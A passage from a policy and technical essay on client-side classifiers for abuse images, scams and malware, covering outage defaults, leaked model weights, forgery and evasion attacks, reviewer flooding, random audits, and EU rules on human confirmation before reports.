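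Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It responded by giving the cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This may well be right for a task the cars usually performed correctly. The same approach would be a poor response to a backlog of suspected criminals, because pressure to clear a queue does not make the classifier more accurate.

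A company that reviews photos or messages could face a similar surge if a faulty update made millions of phones flag the same harmless picture. Its reviewers would be unreachable in practice even though every connection worked. The company could group identical cases or temporarily raise the escalation threshold. A higher threshold would let more violations through but would not accuse anyone without review.

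### Choosing a default for each use

The table compares four uses. For medical alarms, a wrong block causes a needless alarm and a wrong pass causes a missed emergency. The entries are rough judgments, especially those for the length of outages.

| Use | Harm of a wrong block | Harm of a wrong pass | What people can undo | Likely outage | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content reporting | Delayed photo or message; a false report is far worse | An illegal picture spreads or a report comes late | A delay, but not a report or the spread of a picture | Minutes to days | Queue the case and report nobody |
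| Malware | A needed program won't open | Stolen or destroyed files | A hold, but not a theft | Seconds to days | Hold the file briefly, longer if the score is high |
| Payments | No food, fuel or medicine | A limited sum of money | Most losses, through refunds | Usually short, but days in a crisis | Allow up to a limit |
| Medical alarms | Worry, wasted help or a needless shock | Injury or death | A false alarm, but not a death | Seconds to hours | Sound a local alarm, and treat only if delay is dangerous |

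The length of the outage matters most for holds. Let *q* be the probability that a held file is malicious, *M* the harm if it runs, and *h* the cost per hour of withholding an innocent file. Holding the file through an outage of *t* hours is better than releasing it when

(1 − *q*)*ht* < *qM*

With *M* at $1,000 and *h* at $20, a file with a 30 percent chance of being malicious is worth holding through an outage of up to about 21 hours. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the limit is about 15 minutes. Giving every suspicious file the same time limit is therefore crude, although it is easier to explain to users.

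Reporting illegal pictures can usually wait until a phone reconnects, because the phone cannot send them while it is offline. Malware and theft can do harm without a connection, since malware can encrypt files on a disconnected laptop and a shopper can leave with an unpaid-for item. If the owner blocks only the checking server, the service can refuse any upload that arrives without the check's data, much as Apple's plan attached a safety voucher to every photo.

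### Accusations wait, reversible protections don't

These comparisons suggest a simple rule for outages: accusations should wait for review, while the device may apply reversible protections at once.

The first half of the rule makes no difference when a phone is fully offline, because the phone can't send a report to the police anyway. The hard case is when the review system fails but the connection to the police still works. Forwarding every flag would avoid the delay, but in the earlier example the police would then have to sort through 37 false accusations for each real case. Backup reviewers would be a better remedy.

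While a flagged item is queued, the phone should keep it encrypted, record when it was flagged, and delete the record after a set period if no reviewer has asked for it. If the company has updated the model in the meantime, the phone should check the item again before sending it, since the new version may clear it. Phones should also send their queues at different times after a long outage, or the reviewers will face the same kind of surge that Waymo's reviewers did.

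The second half of the rule works well for blurring a picture, locking a screen or pausing a program. It works less well when only the effect on the device is reversible. Waymo could restart a stalled car, but the ambulance had still lost 40 minutes. McAfee's quarantine had a similar flaw, since it cut computers off from the correction. A protection should count as reversible only if someone on the spot can undo it without a connection and before it harms anyone else.

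If a shared family computer displays a message that it has blocked suspected child abuse material, relatives who read it may treat it as an accusation against someone in the family before a reviewer has seen the file. While the reviewer cannot be reached, the device should report only that it could not check the file.

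## What an attacker who holds the weights can still do

Someone with a copy of the classifier can cause its mistakes on purpose, either by making harmless items that it flags (forgery) or by altering harmful ones so that it misses them (evasion). Limiting the device's authority protects well against forgery but does nothing to prevent evasion.

### Why designers should assume that the weights will leak

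A phone needs a model's weights to run it. Encryption can protect the weights in storage, but the phone has to decrypt them before use, and many developers don't encrypt them at all.

In *SoK*, a survey of model theft, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 onward and found 16,500 models in them. They could copy 49 percent of these models in usable form straight from the apps' files. Many apps contain the same model, and after removing duplicates, they could copy 34 percent of about 3,000 distinct models. A Pixel 6 phone needed only 0.02 seconds to decrypt a one-megabyte file, so decryption time does not explain the lack of protection.

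Encrypted models were harder to extract. Nayan and colleagues tried to recover ten from the memory of running apps and got none in full. But some apps would not run the model without a foreign phone number or a local bank account, which a motivated thief could obtain.

One leak can affect many products. According to Nayan and colleagues, an earlier study by Sun, Sun and colleagues, *Mind Your Weight(s)*, found one model in more than 80 apps. The models that study extracted included some for face recognition and malware detection.

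Apple's own models are exposed too. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and devices and found readable weights in 368 of them. The total includes copies of the same model for different devices. They also found the cutoff scores the phone uses to sort messages, next to the American text-message filter.

Having the weights makes a classifier much easier to fool. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a test in which attacks succeeded 89 percent of the time with access to a model's internals and 10 percent without it. Keeping the internals secret is not enough, because another method that used only a model's answers succeeded 67 percent of the time in ten real apps. Of the published defenses that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, half protect the model from theft and none addresses inputs made to fool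 it, although about a third of the attack papers cover such inputs.

In *SoK*, another survey, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) caution that a copied model does not by itself make the whole system exploitable. An attacker also has to get a suitable input to the model, and the phone's user normally controls what goes in. This is less reassuring for the classifiers in this debate, because a scammer writes the message that the scam detector examines, and someone who shares illegal pictures controls both the pictures and the phone.

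### How Apple's hash program got out

Within two weeks of Apple announcing its photo-scanning plan in August 2021, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found NeuralHash hidden in iOS 14.3 and rebuilt it as a program that anyone could run. Another developer, Cory Cornelius, soon produced two different images with the same hash, known as a collision.

Apple replied that the NeuralHash version affected by hash collisions was not the one it would use to detect abuse images, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Apple also pointed to the private second hash on its servers and to human review.

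The version number was a weak defense, because the final program would also have been on every phone. The second hash was a much better defense. If forged pictures passed it, Apple's reviewers were to refer the case to its engineers instead of reporting the user.

In Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, Rescorla answered "Not much". He had expected the program to leak, and a collision between two arbitrary pictures does not match anything on Apple's secret list. But he expected some of the listed hashes to become known eventually, which would leave the second hash and the reviewers as the remaining protection.

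Apple dropped the plan, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices for an undisclosed purpose. They extracted it again from a later version of iOS, 16.2, and conclude that a company cannot keep the design of a client-side scanner secret.

### Forged flags have to fool someone else

If a phone could report its owner to the police by itself, anyone who could forge a flag could cause a false report. If the phone's classifier can only escalate items, a forged item also has to pass a second stage that the attacker cannot examine. For example, if an attacker causes 100,000 forged flags, a secret server check wrongly accepts 1 percent of them, and reviewers wrongly confirm 1 percent of those accepted, the number of false reports falls from 100,000 to 10.

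This estimate may be too favorable. The two checks might make the same mistakes, and a forger can choose pictures that people are likely to misjudge, so a reviewer's error rate on ordinary flags may not apply to forged ones.

The server check has to stay secret, but server software can also leak. Microsoft has never published the design of PhotoDNA, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could test it with leaked code. A company can at least replace a leaked server check and make it hard to probe. Apple planned never to tell users whether a picture had matched, so a forger could not have learned which attempts had passed.

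However, secrecy creates a political problem, because outsiders can study a program on their own phones but can't confirm that a hidden server check detects only what the company says it detects.

A second stage also doesn't protect someone from an attacker who plants real abuse images in their account. Such an attacker doesn't need the weights, and a reviewer would correctly identify the images but wrongly attribute them to the account's owner.

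### Flooding the reviewers

Forged flags can do harm even if the reviewers reject every one. One person reviewing 200 flags a day would need 500 working days to clear 100,000 forged ones, which would cost $120,000 at $30 an hour and eight hours a day. A team of five would need 100 working days, and a report of a child in danger would wait behind the forged flags if the team worked in order of arrival. Rescorla expected human review to stop most false reports to the police, but wrote that things were "not going to be great" if the volume was huge.

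Several measures can shrink the flood before it reaches a person:

- An automatic second check that rejects 99 percent of the forgeries leaves 1,000, or five days of work for one reviewer.
- If the 100,000 flags come from copies of 50 pictures, the company can group identical files and make 50 decisions.
- If one sender can cause no more than 20 reviews a day, an attacker needs 5,000 accounts to cause 100,000 in a day.

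The limit has to apply to senders, because when an attacker sends forged pictures to strangers, the flags come from the strangers' phones, and each phone may produce only one. But the limit is weak against anyone who can get thousands of accounts, as per-card limits were in the Japanese payment fraud. The company also shouldn't discard flags above the limit, or an offender could send 20 forgeries first to keep a real abuse image from being reviewed. It could hold those flags and review a random sample.

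An attacker might also hope the company will clear the backlog by acting on the classifier's output alone, so accusations must wait for review when the queue is full, as well as during an outage.

### Evasion never reaches the second stage

A reviewer can correct a false flag but never receives an item that the prefilter missed. The share of harmful items that the whole system catches is therefore

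share caught = share the prefilter flags × share of those that the second stage confirms

If the prefilter flags 90 percent of harmful items and the second stage confirms 95 percent of those, the system catches 85.5 percent. If offenders learn to evade the prefilter and it flags only 10 percent, the system catches 9.5 percent, and even with a perfect second stage it would catch only 10 percent.

Lowering the escalation threshold reduces accidental misses, but someone who has the model can test an item against any threshold before sending it. The company doesn't see these tests because they run on the attacker's own computer. Updating the model makes evaders start again, but they can resume testing once someone extracts the new version. Updates are more useful for stored files, since a phone can rescan old pictures and flag what the earlier model missed.

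Apple's text-message filter has no later check to catch what it misses. It first separates promotional messages from transactional ones, such as delivery notices, and then sorts the transactional ones into categories. Agyemang and colleagues object that the second step isn't an independent check because it examines the same text as the first. When they altered 20 messages, the first step changed its answer on 13, the second on 10, and both on 5. If the steps failed independently, both would have changed on about 6.5, so these few results do not show that they tend to fail together. The stronger objection is that the second step only chooses a category and can't send a suspicious message to anyone.

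Many misses don't require an attacker to have the weights. The filter's models labeled eight or nine of ten unaltered, handwritten phishing messages as transactional, apparently because the filter looks for advertising. Ten messages are too few to estimate a rate, and Agyemang and colleagues measured only the labels, not whether the messages reached an inbox.

Rescorla found three defenses against forgery in Apple's photo plan, but no clear defense against evasion. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so a forger can't match it but an evader needs almost no effort. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, which makes evasion harder and forgery easier. Keeping NeuralHash secret would have hindered both forgery and evasion, but Apple had promised that outside researchers could inspect it. Rescorla thought the plan assumed that nobody would seriously try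 to evade it, since anyone could turn off iCloud Photos instead.

An attacker's ability to evade the prefilter is a reason not to rely on it when the company's server already has the content. The server can instead check everything with a model that attackers don't have, although the company then loses the prefilter's expected savings. The server can't do this when the content is end-to-end encrypted. Giving the device more authority wouldn't help in either case, because a classifier acting alone would miss the same items.

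### Random audits and their privacy price

A company can look for evasion by examining a random sample of the items that the prefilter did not flag. Studying the model doesn't help an evader here, because the selection has nothing to do with the score. If the company audits a share *a* of unflagged items, someone who sends *n* evading items has at least one of them sampled with probability

1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

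With 1 percent audits and 100 items, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

| Evading items sent | Chance of a sample with 1% audits | Chance of a sample with 0.1% audits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Auditors also have to recognize the item as harmful. If they recognize 95 percent of harmful items, the chance of catching the sender of 100 items falls slightly, to 61.5 percent. The server has to choose the sample, because if the phone chose it, an offender could alter the phone so that it never sent anything incriminating.

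Audits work best against people who send a lot. A 0.1 percent sample will almost certainly include a message from a scammer who sends 10,000, but even a 1 percent sample will probably miss a person who shares five abuse images.

Auditing 1 percent of items would mostly expose innocent people's content. A person who sends 10,000 ordinary photos and messages would have about 100 of them examined. On Microsoft's 2024 volume of 9.6 billion items, the audits would cover 96 million. At 200 items per reviewer per day, that would take 480,000 working days, or about 2,200 people working 220 days a year. If items that evade the classifier were as common as the abuse images Microsoft found, the audits would include about 260 of them, and strangers would look at roughly 370,000 innocent items for each one.

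A server model could examine the sample first and pass on only what it flagged. If it flagged one in 10,000 innocent items, people would see about 9,600 of them instead of 96 million. All 96 million would still leave their owners' phones, and in an encrypted service that would mean breaking the encryption of one message in a hundred.

Such audits would also have broken Apple's promise that its matching process would "learn no information about any non-CSAM image". Selecting card payments at random avoids this problem, since the bank receives their details anyway.

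For scams, recipients can report the messages that the classifier missed. These reports are a better source than random audits because they give the company examples of evasion without exposing a random sample of everyone's conversations. Reporting does not work when both people want to exchange the illegal pictures, which is also when evasion matters most. Random audits are reasonable for software downloads and public posts, but they intrude too much on privacy to use on family photos and private messages.

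### Whether only ordinary users bear the errors

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel argue that large-scale use of NeuralHash would flag many innocent users, while deliberate offenders could evade it fairly easily. Unlike a parent with holiday photos, an offender has a reason to test pictures against the program before sending them.

Their prediction about innocent users is the weaker half of the argument, because they compared faces with one another rather than ordinary photos with a list. They also accept that a match threshold and human review can greatly reduce false accusations.

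The prediction about offenders is technically sound, and designing a perceptual hash that resists attackers who know how it works has been called "a much harder open problem". But many offenders apparently don't try to evade detection. Companies have openly scanned for abuse images for years, and PhotoDNA's code has leaked, yet Meta still acted on 1.5 million items under the European rules in 2024. That figure doesn't measure how many items got through, and it could fall if someone packaged an evasion method in an app that required no skill.

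Evasion would also make each flag less likely to be correct. In the earlier example with a false positive rate of one in a million, the classifier flagged 26,000 real items and 9,600 innocent ones, so its precision was 73 percent. If offenders learned to disguise 80 percent of the real items, it would flag only 5,200 of them and the same 9,600 innocent ones. Precision would fall to 35 percent even though the false positive rate had not changed. A company that measured precision only before release would not notice the drop, and most of the items its reviewers checked would be innocent.

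## What European law requires before a flag becomes a report

European law already requires a person to confirm some flags before a company reports them. The rule is in a temporary regulation on online child sexual abuse, which the EU adopted in July 2026 and which applies until April 3, 2028.

The regulation is an exemption from the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law that makes communications confidential. The directive has covered messaging and webmail services since December 2020, so they need an exemption to scan their users' messages. An earlier exemption lapsed in April 2026 because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, could not agree on an extension. Scanning is still voluntary under the new exemption. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan messages, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026).

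### When a person has to confirm a flag

Article 3(1)(g), in the final text from the Council of the EU, requires companies to "ensure human oversight" of all scanning and to intervene "where necessary". It also bans any report of new abuse images or grooming "without prior human confirmation".

| What the software finds | How it usually finds it | What has to happen before a report |
|---|---|---|
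| A known abuse image | Hash matching | General oversight, with intervention where necessary |
| A possible new abuse image | A classifier | A person confirms it |
| Possible grooming | A classifier for text or traffic data | A person confirms it |

The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), in the version Parliament passed on July 9, describes companies reporting a file when its hash matches that of verified abuse material. A person has therefore already judged the picture that the original hash came from, which isn't the case for a new picture when a classifier flags it.

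The companies' figures support this distinction, since Google's reviewers rejected far fewer hash matches than Yubo's moderators rejected grooming flags. But the regulation treats all hashes alike, even though a perceptual hash may match a different picture from the one a person verified. Lawmakers could have required human confirmation for perceptual matches only.

The ban also applies only to reports. The regulation mentions that a company may block a user's account after finding suspected abuse, but does not require a person to confirm the suspicion first. The ban would therefore not stop software from automatically closing an account like that of the father in San Francisco.

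The regulation also does not define confirmation. It sets no minimum review time and does not specify whether the reviewer must consider the surrounding messages, so a glance at the picture might be enough.

### From flag to complaint

Suppose a father in Lyon emails a doctor a photo of his child's rash, and the email company's classifier flags it as a possible new abuse image. Before using the classifier, the company should have assessed its risks to privacy and consulted a data protection authority. (Companies that were already using a technology have a grace period.) An employee now has to look at the photo. If the employee rejects the flag, the company has to delete the data it no longer needs.

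If the employee confirms the flag, the company must report it without delay to the police or to an organization that works against child abuse. This duty applies to "every case of a reasoned and verified suspicion". The regulation does not define "verified" either, though a match to a known image seems to be enough. The company may store the data for up to 12 months, partly so that the father can challenge what it did.

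A user can complain to the company or a data protection authority, and he can go to court. But the company has to tell him about these options only if it removes his content, blocks his account or suspends a service. If it reports him and leaves his account open, he may first hear of the accusation from the police.

The regulation requires companies to publish how much data they scanned and the error ratio of each technology. The 2021 version also required this, but most companies did not report volumes, so better data will depend on enforcement. National governments must publish the number of children identified and perpetrators convicted, with the first figures due in summer 2027.

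### Why the exemption stops at encrypted messages

Parliament's only substantive change to the Council's draft, according to a July note from the Council of the EU, was to exclude any message to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied".

The words "will be" matter most for on-device classifiers. Without them, a company scanning messages on the phone could have argued that the messages were not yet encrypted, so the exemption applied.

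The exclusion leaves on-device classifiers under the ordinary confidentiality rules, which generally require consent, but does not ban them. A scam warning that users turn on themselves and that sends nothing to anyone fits those rules more easily than a scanner that reports the device's owner. The regulation also leaves Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive in force, so a company generally needs consent to read information stored on someone's device, unless it has to do so to provide a service the person requested.

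Online photo storage is a different kind of service from messaging and email, so Apple's 2021 plan for iCloud Photos would probably have fallen outside the regulation. In that case, the regulation would not have required Apple to have a person confirm a match, although Apple planned to do so anyway.

### What the Commission proposed in 2022

The temporary regulation is meant to last until the EU agrees on the permanent Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which the European Commission proposed in May 2022. Under that proposal, a court or an independent administrative authority could issue a detection order requiring a service that carried a significant risk of abuse to scan for known images, new images or grooming. An order could last up to two years for images and one year for grooming. It could cover encrypted services, which in practice would have meant scanning on the device.

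The Commission wanted the technology to be effective, to extract no more information than necessary and to intrude on privacy as little as possible. It also had to be "sufficiently reliable", which meant keeping errors as low as possible. The proposal set no maximum error rate, so the best available grooming classifier might have qualified even if most of its flags were wrong.

The proposal's requirements for human review were weaker than the temporary regulation's. It required regular oversight, and human intervention where necessary, especially for possible errors and grooming, but it did not require a person at the company to confirm every new image before the company reported it. The Commission relied instead on a new agency, the EU Centre, which would receive all reports, discard "manifestly unfounded" ones and forward the rest to Europol, the EU's police agency, and to national police.

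A report is manifestly unfounded if anyone can see at once, without analyzing the facts or the law, that it does not concern child sexual abuse. A report of a birthday cake photo would meet this test, but a report of a medical photo probably would not. In the earlier example with innocent pictures that look like abuse, precision would rise only from 43 to 51 percent if the EU Centre removed every wrongly confirmed item except the 24,000 lookalikes.

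Parliament and the Council have nevertheless agreed to keep the test. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note on their negotiations in February, records this agreement and a plan for a fundamental rights officer at the EU Centre. Parliament also asked the EU Centre to delete material that turns out not to be abuse and to tell Europol which reports were unfounded. Otherwise, an unfounded report could remain in police files. According to a later Council note, the negotiators also provisionally agreed on companies' reporting duties in May but left detection to be negotiated afterwards.

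### How Parliament and the Council changed the plan

Parliament and, after years of argument, the national governments in the Council rejected the scanning of encrypted messages (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). They disagreed on how to replace the rest of the Commission's detection plan. Parliament kept compulsory orders but limited them to suspects, while in November 2025 the Council dropped compulsory orders and proposed making voluntary scanning permanent.

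| Question | Parliament | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Whose messages may a company scan? | Those of specific suspects | Those of all its users |
| Does the company have a choice? | No, once it receives an order | Yes |
| What may it look for? | Known images | Known images at least, and for many governments new images and grooming |
| Does a judge have to approve? | Yes | No |

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest from the anoni.net community, describes a leaked German diplomatic cable of November 18 on EU governments' views. At least nine governments wanted to let companies scan for known images, new images and grooming. Several others supported scanning for known and new images, and some only for known images. France and Hungary treated grooming as a red line.

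The Council argues that companies find abuse nobody else would find. In the cable, Spain's representative said civil society groups had discovered more than 1,000 child sexual abuse videos on TikTok. The Commission's representative said legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching at scale, which a permanent law could change. When the earlier exemption was about to expire in March, Europol's director expressed grave concern about the effect on criminal investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

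Parliament's negotiators think that scanning everyone is illegal. Markéta Gregorová, who represents the Greens in the talks, told Rudl that any text allowing mass surveillance would fail in court. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argued that mass surveillance does not become lawful because companies do it voluntarily. The preamble to the temporary regulation supports part of this objection, stating that general and indiscriminate monitoring of all users, if permanent, interferes with the confidentiality of communications. Such interference can still be lawful if it is necessary and proportionate, but a permanent law is harder to defend than one with an end date.

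Parliament's approach would also make flags more reliable. On Microsoft's content, a classifier with a false positive rate of one in 10,000 had a precision of 2.6 percent. If a judge limited the same classifier to suspects, and one in 100 of their items were real abuse images, its precision would be about 99 percent. Searching only for known images would avoid the less accurate classifiers. But Parliament's approach would miss new images and offenders whom nobody yet suspects.

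The Council's approach needs human confirmation much more, because it would flag many more innocent people. A judge first decides whether a company may search someone's messages, and a reviewer then decides whether what the company found justifies a report.

### The leaked compromise

The sixth round of negotiations, on September 29, ended without agreement on private chats (Rudl 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). According to the summary of the meeting's official record in *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson 2026), Ireland, which was leading the Council's work, had no authority from the other governments to accept orders covering suspects' private messages. Some governments opposed orders against specific users, while others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. Some might have accepted milder safeguards, such as search plans and checks after the fact, if these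 did not delay voluntary scanning.

A draft leaked on December 1 would combine the two approaches by letting companies continue to scan voluntarily and letting authorities issue detection orders broader than those Parliament wants. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, told Reuter that adding further measures to mass surveillance is not a compromise.

Fazi (2026) writes in *The EU is sneaking mass surveillance through the backdoor* that the draft would let an independent administrative authority order a company to scan all its users' messages without a court's approval. The Commission's 2022 proposal already let such an authority issue orders, so this would be a return to that idea, though Fazi presents it as an escalation. It would also be a defeat for Parliament's demand for a judge's approval.

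The other part concerns encryption. The German Bar Association says that the draft removes the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Fazi writes that encrypted messages would still be excluded, but that the draft does not rule out scanning them on the device before encryption. Under either reading, a company might be able to scan a message that its phones were about to encrypt. The Council had left room for such a change. When it accepted Parliament's exclusion in July, it said that this did not determine its position on the permanent law, according to the CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*.

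The national governments' ambassadors met on December 2 to discuss their negotiating position, and the next round with Parliament is set for December 8, when Ireland hopes to finish. Lithuania, which takes over from Ireland in January, does not intend to spend energy on the matter, according to an unnamed Brussels source cited in *Chat Control* (Alexandersson, 2026). If the talks fail, the temporary regulation continues to apply until April 2028, including its human confirmation rule and its exclusion of encrypted messages.

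### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a more demanding rule for another technology, remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passersby with a list of wanted people. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone may act on it. EU lawmakers postponed this requirement from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027.

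This is nearly the strict form of the principle, because even a match with a very high score requires confirmation. It also covers any action, whereas the rule on abuse images covers only reports. "Separately" is the most important word, because the second check adds much less if the second reviewer can see that the first agreed.

EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person in police, border, migration and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Those are the uses in which a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. The rule does not cover unlocking a phone with one's face, since the phone only checks whether the user is who they claim to be. It also does not cover filters for abuse images or scams. A company may therefore need two people to confirm a face match in a shop but only one to confirm that a customer's photo shows child abuse.

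### Whether a flag is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that an earlier automated step can count as the decision. Escalating a flag to a person may therefore not satisfy Article 22, even if that person decides whether to report it.

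SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score, but it declined to disclose how it weighted her data. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The German court handling the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan to someone with a poor score. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, people would have no protection at the stage that mattered, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

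The case for treating a prefilter's flag in the same way is strongest where reviewers confirm almost everything. Otherwise, a company could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to approve every flag. European data protection authorities have long said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome. The flag itself also has a consequence, since it sends a private photo to a stranger. Colorado's law reaches a similar result by covering automated output that "materially influences" a decision.

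On the other hand, a reviewer can look at the picture, while the bank that used SCHUFA's score received only a number. If only 2.6 percent of flags are right, a competent reviewer rejects about 37 of every 38, so the flag can hardly determine the outcome. If every flag counted as a decision, companies would face the same legal restrictions whether or not they escalated, so they would have less reason to pay for review.

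The second argument is stronger for a prefilter whose reviewers reject many cases than for a very precise one. If reviewers confirm 99.5 percent of flags, they may be following the software, or the software may be right that often, and the confirmation rate alone cannot show which. A company could defend itself by showing that its reviewers reject harmless test pictures planted among the flags.

A company is in a harder position when it reports a known image without anyone opening it. No person takes part after the match, so the remaining question is whether a report to the police significantly affects someone. It probably does if it can lead to a search of their home or email, although the police still have to decide whether to act. Article 22 allows automated decisions that EU or national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. The temporary regulation is a doubtful basis for that authorization,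 because its preamble says it does not provide a legal ground for processing personal data.

Article 22 also partly fills the gap the regulation leaves for closed accounts. Losing years of email and photos is very likely a significant effect, so software generally may not close an account that holds them by itself. But the GDPR permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the user's explicit consent, if the user can then have a person reconsider them. A company that met those conditions could close the account first and review the case afterward, which the principle would forbid.
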